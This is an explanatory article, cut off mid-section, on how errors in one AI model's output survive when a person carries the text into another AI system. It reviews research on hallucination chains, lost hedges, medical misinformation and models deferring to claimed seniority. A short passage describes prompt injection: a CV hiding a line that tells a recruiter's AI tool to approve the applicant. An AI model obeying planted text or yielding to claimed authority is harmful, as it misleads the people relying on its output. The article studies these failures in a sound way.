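# Errors that pass from one AI model to another when a person carries the text

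## How text written by one model reaches another by hand

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a small piece of text. Consumer chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, as do many of the tools that lawyers, doctors, editors and programmers now use to read and draft documents. Even when no software connects a chatbot to a professional tool, people often move text from one to the other by copying and pasting, printing, uploading, retyping or speaking it, and any mistakes in the text can move with it.

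The author model is the model that wrote the text, the courier is the person who carries it, and the receiving system is the AI system that takes it in. A handover is any point where text passes between a model and a person. A carried error is an error in the author model's text that reappears in the receiving system's output.

Suppose a tenant wants to leave her flat, and her thirty-page lease requires 60 days' notice. She uploads the lease to a chatbot and asks for a one-page summary. The chatbot takes a number from a clause about repairs and writes that the notice period "appears to be 30 days". The first handover is from the chatbot to the tenant. She keeps the half of the summary she needs, changes the wording to "the notice period is 30 days", and pastes the result into a legal advice charity's online form. This is the second handover, because the charity uses an AI tool to turn each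 client's account into a case note and a draft letter. The tool drafts a letter giving the landlord 30 days' notice and works out a moving date. At the third handover, a caseworker reads the draft and decides whether to send it. Neither the tool nor the caseworker has the lease to check it against, and the tool never received the tenant's question to the chatbot or the words "appears to be".

### What the receiving model gets

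The charity's tool processes the tenant's account as a sequence of tokens, like any other text. The account doesn't show that a chatbot wrote the sentence about notice, when the chatbot wrote it, or whether anyone checked it against the lease, unless somebody typed those facts in.

A chat window may record which words the user pasted and which she typed, but the model usually receives the whole message as one block, so the boundary between them can be lost. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, tested the effect with 300 editing tasks. Each task contained a text to edit and, on the next line, a casual remark from the user that made no request. A careful human editor would leave the remark out, but all 20 models tested sometimes worked it into the edited text, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro turned "I barely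 slept last night" into a phrase about a sleepless night in the technical question it was editing. Adding an extra blank line did not significantly reduce the error rate for any model. Explicit markers around the pasted text reduced it for 19 of the 20, and lowered Claude Opus 4.8's rate from 19% to 2%.

The readers in that experiment were models, and the remarks were harmless, so it measures whether a model can find the boundary between two sources, but not whether the model then treats what it finds as true. Markers of this kind have begun to appear in products. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, for example, now flags longer pastes in one of its chat boxes, but the flag shows only that the text was pasted, not who wrote it. And as Panthi and colleagues point out, someone who composes a whole message elsewhere and pastes it in one go hides the boundary inside the paste, which is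 roughly what the tenant did.

A model may still guess from style whether a person or an AI wrote a text. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that the leading models can do this from a single text, which weakens any claim that the receiving model can't detect a text's origin. This doesn't help much with the lease, though. A tool built to draft letters may have no instruction to guess, and a correct guess that a chatbot wrote the sentence about notice wouldn't show when it was written or whether anyone had checked it. A provenance mark, meaning a label or record of where a text came from, would have to supply those details.

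### Mistakes and planted instructions

The wrong notice period is a hallucination, a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models" and gives an example. A widely used chatbot was asked for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the researchers behind the work, and confidently produced three different titles, all wrong. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) attribute hallucinations partly to how developers score models. If a test counts only correct answers, a model that guesses will on average outscore one that answers "I don't know".

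How often a model invents information depends heavily on the model and the task. In *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026), a test of conversations about stroke care, several models from mid-2026 made no hallucination errors, while OpenAI's o3 had made nine in October 2025. Reading outpatient prescriptions from India is evidently harder. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) counted about three invented entries per run for GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 3.7 for Claude Opus 5. So no single error rate can be used to estimate how many errors people carry from one model to another, and a rate from last year's model may be badly out of date.

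Prompt injection can use the same route, but here someone deliberately places text in a document so that a model reading it will treat the text as an instruction. The standard example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI tool to approve the candidate. This can work because a language model has no built-in division between instructions and data, as David C explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. Developers can train a model to favour their own instructions or mark which part is data, which lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. Someone who copies a page with hidden text on it may pass on the instruction without having seen it.

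### What a courier changes

When two programs pass text to each other automatically, they do it the same way every time. They can forward the whole output, attach the original request and keep a log. A person who carries the text by hand drops the question and the rest of the chat, picks the passages that seem useful, rewords some of them and hands over the result under their own name. The person can also notice and fix a wrong number, which a program that only forwards text can't do.

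People who carry text from one model to another do not reliably correct its errors. In a survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG (2025), 57% of Australian workers said they had relied on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy, and 51% said they had presented AI-generated content as their own. The same researchers' international survey found that over half of workers hid their AI use from their bosses, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page. Both findings rely on workers' accounts of their own habits. A patient or a litigant with more at stake may well check more, or may know less about how to check.

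Honest couriers can also forget where a text came from. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people come up with ideas and write a sentence on each, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot, and asked them a week later what had come from them and what from the chatbot. People were least accurate about work that mixed the two. When the chatbot had supplied the idea and the person had written the sentence, the odds of naming the idea's source correctly were 95% lower than when the person had done both, though the share of correct answers fell by less than that. Participants also overrated their own accuracy. A courier who edits a chatbot's paragraph is doing mixed work, and may be unable to say accurately where it came from, even when asked.

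The programmer Simon Willison (2026) has shared Niklas Gruhn's term "meat proxy" for people who paste AI output to their colleagues unread. The accompanying advice is to read the output, understand it, validate it, and then answer in your own words. This is good advice, but while rewording is supposed to show that the person checked the output, the receiving model can't tell from the reworded text whether they did.

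People also tend to drop caveats when they reword a text. In *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025) played people one-minute economic forecasts and paid them to pass the content on faithfully in a voice message. Other people then heard either the original or the retold version. Retelling reduced listeners' sensitivity to what the forecast predicted by 34%, and their sensitivity to how reliable it was by 91%. When the researchers asked the speakers afterwards, they knew how reliable the original had been, but it hadn't come to mind while they were talking. A reminder on the recording screen to pass on both the prediction and its reliability removed the gap between the two losses. Both speakers and listeners were people and no text changed hands, so the result applies far better to someone who retypes a model's text from memory or explains it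 aloud than to someone who pastes it word for word.

Tshilidzi Marwala's *The Invisible Handshake* (United Nations University, 2026) says that millions of people feed one chatbot's answer to another for polish or a second opinion. Marwala argues that the second model, built to assist, completes the idea instead of questioning it. The user gets what looks like independent confirmation, although the second model shares much of the first one's data and assumptions. With every transfer, Marwala writes, "context diminishes, assumptions become stronger and confidence grows".

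The article is an opinion essay without data. Its point about context is hard to dispute, but its point about confidence is too simple. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran automatic chains in which a model relayed a text to a fresh copy of itself a hundred times, with no person carrying it. Hedged phrases were among the first to disappear, often within a step or two. But when the chains started from ten texts on artificial sweeteners that ranged from very tentative to absurdly certain, all ten drifted towards the same moderate tone, with tentative texts gaining confidence and overconfident ones losing it. Graeber and colleagues' human listeners likewise judged unreliable forecasts to be more reliable than they were, and reliable ones less. So confidence grows mainly where the author model had hedged, as it had about the tenant's notice period.

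### What can happen to an error

A person or a model may catch the error along the way and correct or remove it. Otherwise it may travel unchanged, as when the chatbot wrote "30 days" and the same figure appears in the case note. It may harden, meaning that a hedged statement becomes a firm one, as when "appears to be" became "is". Or a person or model may build on it. The tool calculated a moving date from the false notice period, and the tenant could then book a van for that date. This last outcome is the hardest to undo, because correcting the notice period later does not change the moving date.

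An error can go through more than one of these, as the tenant's did when it hardened before the tool built on it. If the courier happens to leave out the bad passage, the error disappears without anyone noticing it, and it should be counted with the caught ones. Softer wording doesn't prove that an error was caught. *When Generated Information Returns* (2026), which simulates models writing news articles from earlier model-written articles, finds that recycled articles led to more complete false claims in later ones but fewer open endorsements of them. The charity's tool might likewise have written "according to the client, the notice period is 30 days", which is more careful but still gives the wrong number.

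### Counting the survivors

A simple formula gives the number of errors that get all the way through:

surviving errors = texts × error rate × (1 − catch rate of check 1) × (1 − catch rate of check 2) × …

The error rate here is the share of texts with a material error, meaning one that would matter to a decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that couriers carry 1,000 chatbot summaries and 100 of them contain such an error. The couriers catch 20% of the errors, which leaves 80. The receiving model catches 30% of those, which leaves 56, and the professional at the end catches half of the rest, which leaves 28. The formula counts only errors that were in the original summaries, not those the receiving model adds. It also counts a false date as one error even if three further decisions depend on it.

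The multiplication holds only if each catch rate describes the errors that the earlier checks let through. *Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis* (2026) applies this rule to a system in which a model drafts an analysis, a fixed set of rules screens it and a second model validates it. The last factor is the chance that the validator accepts a draft, given that the draft is wrong and has passed the screen. Testing the validator on wrong drafts that haven't been screened would measure a different probability.

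The same invented totals show how much this can matter if 50 of the 100 errors are glaring and 50 are subtle. Couriers catch 40% of the glaring errors, the receiving model 60% and the professional 90%. The professional catches 10% of the subtle errors, and the other two catch none. Tested separately on all 100 errors, the three still catch 20%, 30% and 50%.

| Check | Catch rate on all 100 errors | Errors that reach it | Catch rate on those |
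|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | 20% | 100 | 20% |
| Receiving model | 30% | 80 | 22.5% |
| Professional | 50% | 62 | about 25% |

About 46 errors survive, compared with the 28 expected from the separate test scores. The early checks had already caught the errors that were easy to find, so the professional faced mostly hard ones.

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, derived a general formula for how often two checks both miss an error. They studied breast X-rays that a doctor reads with the help of software that highlights suspicious spots. If the doctor and the software examine each case separately, the chance that both miss a cancer is the product of their miss rates plus a covariance term, which is positive when the cases that are hard for one are also hard for the other. For the receiving model and the professional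 in the table, the product is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and the covariance is 0.12, so 47 errors in 100 would get past the pair instead of 35. The covariance is negative when the second check is strong where the first is weak. The pair then misses fewer errors than the product alone would give, so the second check may be worth having even if its overall score is mediocre.

Two models have correlated errors when they share more mistakes than chance would predict. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) compared two AI-text detectors from the same developer on a standard test set, and their errors were correlated. The newer one, Pangram 4, missed only 4% of the AI-written texts that the other had caught, but 36% of those the other had missed. These percentages don't apply to models checking text that a person has carried over from another model, because recognizing a machine's style is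 different from finding an error such as a wrong notice period. But anyone who used Pangram 4 as a second check, knowing only its overall score, would expect it to catch more of the first detector's misses than it does.

The share of errors a checker catches also depends on what it believes about the text. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked AI-written drafts and could look up facts, with each lookup taking a stated amount of time. The true error rate in one set of 40 drafts was 30%. When the prompt gave it as 3%, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per draft, out of a usual maximum of nine. This was reasonable given the false figure, because the prompt weighted time and mistakes so that full checking was worthwhile only above an error rate of 4.5%. The reviewer was able to correct errors, and did so whenever a lookup exposed a wrong figure.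 A person who passes text to another model and adds "I've been through this and it's all correct" is also making a claim about the error rate. If the receiving model accepts the claim, it may catch a smaller share of the errors in that text.

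## False figures passed along a chain of models

The tenant's wrong notice period passed through two AI systems with a person in between. In most experiments on how errors travel, software passes each model's text directly to the next model. These experiments can measure what models do to an error, but not what a person carrying the text would notice, drop or reword.

The idea that false text leads a model to write more false text is older than these chains. In an early test in 2023, GPT-3.5 answered two-choice questions, such as whether apples are red or blue, after being shown up to ten wrong answers presented as its own. One or two wrong answers made little difference, but after ten the model answered wrongly about 70% of the time under most of the instructions tested. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and it was continuing a pattern rather than working on another model's text.

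Two experiments from 2026 are closer to the tenant's case, but their results seem to conflict. In one, false figures got harder to catch as they moved along the chain, while in the other, hallucination scores fell with each model.

### From a raw figure to approved prose

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, chained four copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The Researcher extracts figures from company filings with the US financial regulator. The Analyst calculates changes and ratios from the Researcher's text. The Writer turns the results into a report of 300 to 500 words, and the Reviewer checks whether the report contradicts itself. Only the Researcher receives the filings, and each later model receives only the text from the model before it.

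In their example, the Researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The Analyst calculates that costs rose by 8.3%. The Writer describes "significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply chain disruptions. The Reviewer finds no contradiction and approves the report as "well-structured analysis with sound reasoning". A rise of 8.3% to $71.2 billion implies that costs were about $65.7 billion the year before, so by the example's own numbers costs would actually have fallen by about 4%, and the Writer has explained a rise that never happened. As with the tenant's moving date, the false growth rate and its explanation would remain even if someone corrected the original figure.

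Singh and Pawar planted 346 false figures in the Researcher's answers to 140 questions. They moved amounts of money up or down by 15–40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. They ran two detectors on the text at every stage. One was GPT-4o, used as an auditor to flag suspicious claims without seeing the true figures. The other, the number checker, was a simple program that compared the figures in the text with the true ones.

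| Text examined | GPT-4o flagged | Number checker flagged | At least one flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The biggest drop came at the Analyst step. Anyone with the filing can look up $71.2 billion, but checking the 8.3% requires finding both years' costs and redoing the calculation. The Reviewer made little difference because it edited the report without changing the form of the facts. In the final text, 82 of the 346 false figures (23.7%) got past both detectors.

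Some of those 82 may have dropped out of the text, leaving nothing for a detector to flag. When Singh and Pawar ran a similar pipeline on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with no checks, the share of false figures still present fell from 96.8% in the Researcher's text to 60.7% in the Reviewer's. That was a different model, so the percentages don't apply exactly here. Dropping out also can't explain the whole decline. In the final text, the two detectors together flagged 76.3% of the false figures, so at least that many were still there in some form. GPT-4o flagged at most two-thirds of those still there, compared with 72% at the start.

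A better detector helps up to a point. On the Researcher's text, where false figures are easiest to find, Llama 3 70B flagged 51.4% of them and Qwen3.5-397B flagged 87.0%. Models generally did better on percentages, where a large shift often looks absurd, than on amounts of money. Newer models would probably score higher. But $71.2 billion is a believable cost for a company of Boeing's size, and a model that can judge only whether a number is believable has no basis for flagging it. The charity's tool has the same problem with the tenant's 30 days, which is an ordinary notice period.

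### Checking at every step or only at the end

Singh and Pawar then ran the Gemini pipeline three ways. With no checks, 60.7% of the false figures remained in the final report. With one automatic check after the Reviewer, 58.4% remained. With a check after each of the first three models, and a note listing the wrong figures and their correct values for the next model, only 16.2% remained.

They conclude that when you check matters more than whether you check. The comparison doesn't quite support this, because the checks had different powers. The final check could flag a false figure, but no model came after it to correct the figure, so it could hardly have lowered the number of false figures in the report. A person who receives a flagged report can fix it or send it back. In the first experiment, the number checker still found 67.1% of the false figures in the Reviewer's text, so a final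 check that could correct them might have removed many. Somebody would also have had to find the growth rates and explanations built on them.

The checks along the way flagged 266 figures, all but one of which were false. They left 96 of the 140 reports free of planted errors, compared with 28 for the end check. But in 87 cases the next model removed the false figure without adding the correct one. The average quality score was 3.93 out of 5 with these checks, 4.44 with the end check and 4.16 with no check. The grader assessed only internal consistency, so a fluent report built on a false figure could score higher than an accurate report with a missing figure.

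Singh and Pawar also offer a formula for predicting survival, which multiplies the shares of false figures that escape each check. The check after the Researcher missed 24.6%, the one after the Analyst 48.3% and the one after the Writer 89.3%:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

By this formula, 10.6% of the figures should escape all three checks, but 23.1% did (80 of the 346). The gap arises because Singh and Pawar calculated all three rates over the full 346, not over the figures that earlier checks had missed. The first check missed 85 figures. If the other two had been independent of it, they would have caught about 48 of those, but they caught five. All three checks were the same program, so if it couldn't match a figure because of how the figure was written (say, 71200 in one place and $71.2B in another), it was likely to miss that figure every time.

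The final report contained 16.2% of the false figures. That looks closer to the prediction, but partly by luck, because at least 24 of the 80 missed figures dropped out of the text without any check flagging them.

Most of the false figures were no longer in the text when the last check ran, so the 89.3% does not show that a false figure is almost impossible to recover once it is part of a narrative, as Singh and Pawar conclude. The last column below divides the share flagged by the share still in the text, assuming that every flag was for a figure still there.

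| Check after | Still in the text | Flagged, out of all 346 | Flagged, out of those still there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 96.8% | 75.4% | 78% |
| Analyst | 70.2% | 51.7% | 74% |
| Writer | 24.6% | 10.7% | 43% |

The last check was weaker than the others, but it still caught about four in ten of the false figures it could have caught.

Repeating a check can also help when it finds almost nothing new. The first check flagged 75.4% of the false figures, yet 70.2% were still in the Analyst's text, so at least 45% had been flagged and remained anyway. After a second round of notes, 24.6% remained in the Writer's text, compared with 65.9% in the pipeline without checks. Singh and Pawar sensibly advise investing in the first check before any other, but they didn't run the pipeline with that check alone.

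All of these checks were made with access to the true figures, which a receiving system often doesn't have. The charity's tool could run the same check at every step and still not verify the notice period, because the tenant still has the lease.

### Chains in which the hallucination score fell

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains, half with two models and half with three, on ten topics such as photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. They studied errors the models made by themselves in these runs. They split each answer into single claims and gave the answer a hallucination score from 0 to 1. The score combined how closely the claims matched a list of reference facts with a judge model's verdict, so a score of 0.422 doesn't mean that 42.2% of the claims were false.

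In the three-model chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last, and factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. In the two-model chains, the score fell from 0.413 to 0.345 and accuracy barely changed.

Jamshidi and colleagues also traced how claims changed from one answer to the next. The next model corrected 35.2% of them, weakened 19.4%, left 21.3% as uncorrected hallucinations and made 7.3% worse. Another 11.4% disappeared, and 3.8% were correct claims that the next model distorted or needlessly removed. Some of the improvement therefore comes from dropping or weakening claims rather than correcting them, and a weakened claim may still be false.

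GPT-5.3's average score equals the average of the first-place scores, and Llama 3 70B's equals the third-place score, so the main chains seem to have always run from GPT-5.3 to DeepSeek-V3 to Llama. The score might therefore have fallen because Llama gets better (lower) scores than GPT-5.3 in any position.

Comparing all six possible orders helps to separate the effect of the chain from the effect of Llama. Chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 or 0.338, well below the 0.418 that GPT-5.3 averaged when it went first, so more than half of the fall seems to come from the chain and the rest from Llama. The loss of accuracy may be due to Llama alone, because the same chains finished with an accuracy of 0.789 or 0.791, about what GPT-5.3 scored when it went first.

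The judge could also be a source of error. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-scores a system in which three models plan a trip, and finds that when one model pointed out another's mistake, the judge marked the remark as a hallucination. If that happened here, it would have raised the scores of the later models, which have earlier answers to criticize, so it wouldn't explain a fall.

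*Hallucination Cascade* also lists chains with planted errors and chains of five and seven models, but gives no separate results for either. The planted errors would have made the best comparison with Singh and Pawar's. In a companion paper, *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), Jamshidi reports that hallucinations grew under adversarial conditions and in networks with many connections between models. So even in the same researcher's work, passing text between models doesn't reliably remove errors.

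### Why the two results differ

The most likely explanation is that the models received different inputs. In Jamshidi and colleagues' chains, every model received the original prompt and all the earlier answers, so it could answer the question afresh. In Singh and Pawar's pipeline, every model after the Researcher received only the previous text and had nothing to compare it to.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, planted errors in six arrangements of models that answered questions requiring facts from several documents. When the error was in the input that all the models shared, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one model's input contained the error and the rest had a clean copy, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. The largest of the three models they tested was the most accurate on clean inputs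 but still lost 21 to 33 points when the shared input was wrong. Singh and Pawar's pipeline resembles the shared case, since everything after the Researcher derives from the false text.

The question alone wouldn't have corrected the errors in that pipeline. A prompt about photosynthesis helps a model correct an earlier answer because the model already has a good deal of information about photosynthesis. It would have much less to check an answer against if it had Singh and Pawar's question about Boeing without the filing, or the tenant's question without the lease.

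The two experiments also measured different things. Singh and Pawar checked whether individual numbers, chosen to be plausible, persisted along the chain. Jamshidi and colleagues averaged over all the claims in an answer, so one false number that persisted could go unnoticed among many claims that had improved. Both results could well hold in the same chain.

A courier's handover is more like Singh and Pawar's pipeline, because the charity's tool gets only the tenant's account. Some receiving systems can search for information, which might let them check a notice period set by law but not one that appears only in a private contract. Neither experiment had a human in the chain, so neither shows how often someone in the tenant's position would spot the mistake.

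She could also attach the lease. Yu and colleagues found that retrieving evidence for just one well-chosen model in each arrangement raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points, while the models processed only 16% more text. They planted no errors in that test, so it doesn't show whether evidence would correct a false figure already in the text.

### Editing and translating the same text many times

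Models can also introduce errors into a text that was correct when they received it. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields of work and pairs of editing instructions, the second of which should undo the first. In one pair, the model had to split a non-profit's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merge them again in date order. Each instruction went to the model in a fresh session. A perfect model would return the original document after ten pairs, or 20 edits. By then, the best three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had corrupted about 25% of the content on average, and the average for all 19 was about 50%.

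After two edits, the same three models had lost only 3% to 6%, so the 25% can overstate the damage to a text that someone edits once and sends on. About 80% of the total loss came from rare round trips that each lowered a document's score by at least ten points out of a hundred. Even after 20 edits, 62% of Gemini's runs and 45% of GPT-5.4's had no failure that large. A courier who asks for one or two edits will therefore usually get the document back nearly intact, but occasionally with serious damage.

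The type of damage depends on the model. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best mostly altered it. A missing row in a set of accounts may disrupt the layout or leave a total that doesn't add up, but a row with the wrong amount looks like any other row. The damage also depends on the kind of document, and 17 of the 19 models could edit Python code without losing anything. Newer models are probably better at all of this, since the score after 20 edits rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, with 16 months between the two versions.

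In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), Mohamed, Geng and colleagues had small models translate English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. Llama 3.1 8B did this through Thai with a news item about a lorry driver fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. By the tenth round, the text said that a bus had been fined $50,000, and by the hundredth, that a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock. The number 50,000 stayed the same, but it had changed from the price of a car to a fine and then to a payout. A program that only compared numbers, like the one in Singh and Pawar's checks, would have missed these errors.

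People don't normally translate a text into Thai and back a hundred times, and much stronger models have replaced the ones in this study. The rate of loss also depended heavily on the language. On news articles, Llama's chains through Thai lost facts more than four times as fast as its chains through French. Lower randomness settings and stricter instructions slowed the drift but did not stop it.

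### What happens to hedges

The tenant herself changed "appears to be 30 days" to "is 30 days", but a model could have made the same change. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase or rewrite single sentences from scientific findings and radiology reports. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged which version sounded more certain, and its judgments matched the consensus of human raters more closely than the average rater's did. One radiologist had listed chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone, and Qwen3 8B's paraphrase gave the disease as the cause.

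Depending on the model, 30% to 49% of the rewritten sentences were more or less certain than the originals. As in Ghafouri and Ferrara's automatic chains, certainty moved in both directions, but here most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. On the scientific findings, four of the five models made 50% to 75% of the most tentative sentences more certain, and 20% to 50% of the most certain ones less so.

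To see whether the effect builds up, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times. With scientific findings, most of the change came at the first pass. With radiology sentences, the change kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of them more certain after one pass and 40% after five, while the share that became less certain stayed roughly flat. This is possibly because the radiology sentences contained about three times as many expressions of uncertainty per 100 words as the scientific ones, so there were more for a model to drop. Similar repeated paraphrasing happens when a patient asks a chatbot to reword a scan report, then asks again because the result is still too technical.

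Belem and colleagues added instructions to preserve the meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original level of certainty. Together, these reduced the share of paraphrased scientific findings that came out more or less certain than the originals from 50.6% to 40.1%. The instruction about certainty also made increases and decreases about equally common, so the models no longer tended to increase certainty.

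Sometimes the format leaves no room to express doubt. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) makes this argument about programs in which one model passes another a search query, a command or a short answer. A model can produce the same query whether it is nearly sure or guessing, and the recipient can't tell which. A form filled in by hand can have the same effect. If the charity's website had a box labelled "notice period in days", the tenant could enter 30 but not "appears to be 30".

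## False advice in a discharge note and in a social media post

A model that receives a text and has nothing to check it against can still respond to how the text looks and who seems to have written it. "Notice period: 30 days (clause 14.2)" looks more reliable than "I think it's 30 days", even if both are wrong. Most experiments on this effect come from medicine. They tested models as readers, but nobody carried the text from one AI system to another.

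Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, in New York, published the main study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. They put false medical claims into real hospital discharge notes, which sum up a patient's stay and give advice for afterwards. They also used health myths from Reddit and 300 short clinical scenarios written by physicians. Mount Sinai's press release, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, quotes a discharge note that advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to "drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms". The researchers asked each model to identify incorrect or made-up medical information and counted how often it accepted the false claim.

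Accounts of the study's size differ. The press release gives nine models and more than a million prompts, while Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) gives 20 models and more than a million prompts. The published study covers 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, the figures given in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation*, which reposts *The Lancet*'s own summary.

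With neutral wording, the models accepted about 32% of the false claims overall. *Medical False Statements* (Dennstädt) reports a rate of 46.1% for discharge notes and 8.9% for Reddit posts. The rate for the physicians' scenarios was also low.

### Different formats, different claims

Eyal Klang, one of the study's leaders, concluded in the press release that the wording of a claim affects these models more than its accuracy does. The fivefold gap between discharge notes and Reddit posts doesn't establish this, because the two differed in their claims as well as their format. The Reddit posts contained myths that were already circulating, including one about rectal garlic, and the models' training data probably includes corrections of many of them. The physicians' additions to the discharge notes were new and often mild, such as advice to dissolve a laxative in hot water to activate its ingredients.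 A false line is also harder to find in a long, otherwise accurate note than in a post that contains little else.

The physicians' scenarios were also clinical texts, but the models accepted few of the false claims in them, so a clinical setting alone can't explain the 46.1%. The same difficulty arises with scientific papers. *Style over Substance?*, a 2026 experiment on AI peer review, points out that papers with different styles usually differ in content and quality too, so a fair test needs the same paper in several styles.

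Omar's team came closer to a fair test when they kept each claim the same and changed only the argument around it, using ten kinds of fallacy. Acceptance rose when the prompt began "A senior clinician with extensive experience confirms the following statement" and when it included a slippery-slope argument that ignoring the statement could have serious medical consequences. The other eight fallacies lowered acceptance or made no significant difference. Appealing to popularity by saying that many people supported the statement lowered acceptance the most, from about 32% to about 12%.

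The models also had to report whether the text contained a fallacy, so an obviously bad argument may have been a clue that something was wrong. Text that a person carries from one model to another may lack that clue, because a chatbot that tidies up a patient's account may well delete "everyone online swears by it" and keep the advice.

The clinician's endorsement raised acceptance in the discharge notes and the scenarios but made no material difference to the Reddit myths, so it may matter most when a claim is already plausible. Models also deferred to apparent seniority in EchoBench, a test in which a confident user asks a model to confirm a wrong answer about a medical image. According to *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet abandoned a correct answer in 46% of these trials and GPT-4.1 in 59%, and users who presented themselves as senior physicians were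 the most effective at pressuring models.

Larger models accepted fewer false claims in the discharge-note study. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training) accepted more than 45% of them on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. GPT-4o accepted 10.6%, and the small Gemma-3-4b-it accepted over 60%. Models with extra medical training did worse than general ones, so a hospital can't assume that a specialist model is safer. One medical model, MediPhi, accepted no false claims, but only because it refused to answer almost every prompt. A model that rejects everything can score as well as a careful one because the acceptance rate counts only the false claims that a model accepts.

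### How a vague remark becomes a clinical record

A chatbot can make a claim sound more authoritative than it should, even when nobody intends it to. For example, a man recovering from oesophagitis might type "someone on the ward said milk's good for it, so I have a glass most nights", and ask a chatbot to turn his notes into a clear medical summary.

The chatbot puts the remark under the heading "Discharge advice", which implies that the hospital gave the advice, though the person on the ward who said it might have been another patient. Medical summaries usually state amounts and times, so the chatbot guesses them, and the remark starts to look like a prescription: "a glass" becomes "200 ml" and "most nights" becomes "once daily". The chatbot also hardens "someone said milk's good for it" into "cold milk relieves the symptoms of oesophagitis". If the man asks for references, it may cite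 a real guideline on oesophagitis that doesn't mention milk.

The man wanted clear notes, and each change made them look clearer. The next model receives a heading, a dose, a firm statement and a reference, but not his original message.

Models may give extra weight to firm statements. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated unqualified general statements about research findings as more credible than laypeople did, while psychologists and biomedical researchers rated them as less credible than laypeople did. If one model makes a statement firmer, another model might therefore rate it as more credible than a specialist would. But a change of wording affected the models' ratings much as it affected laypeople's, so the models may simply rate scientific statements highly regardless of phrasing.

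Authority also depends on whether the style suits the apparent speaker. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) had models rate meaningless statements attributed to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. When the statements used New Age language, most of the models rated the spiritual leader as more credible, while people favored the scientist. When the same sentence structures used the vocabulary of physics, the models rated the scientist as more credible in ten of twelve comparisons. The scientist's rating changed little between the two versions, so most of the shift came from a lower rating for the spiritual leader, who was a poor match for the language of physics.

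A clinical summary that named a patient as its author might lose credibility in the same way. But the person carrying the text rarely adds such a line, so the model has to infer the speaker from the style. Even a label may not be enough, since *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models judge who is speaking more by style than by label.

Style is often a reasonable guide to whether medical text is reliable, because doctors' letters are right about medicine more often than Reddit posts are. A model that gave both equal weight would be of little use in a hospital. But style is a useful guide only while reliable and unreliable texts tend to look different, and chatbots can make them look the same.

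Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 200 medical summaries are reliable. Professionals wrote most of these, so 80 of them are in polished clinical prose, compared with 10 of the unreliable ones. A polished summary has an 80 in 90 chance of being reliable, or 89%. If everyone runs their summary through a chatbot, all 200 are polished, and the chance falls to 50%. A model that learned from the older texts would still treat a polished summary as 89% likely to be reliable.

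### Models' preference for model-written text

A chatbot's prose may also have an advantage when another model reads it. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) took 109 product descriptions and 100 scientific abstracts, all written by people, and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write rival versions. They then asked several models which product to recommend or which paper to include in a literature review. They presented each pair in both orders because some models tend to pick whichever comes first.

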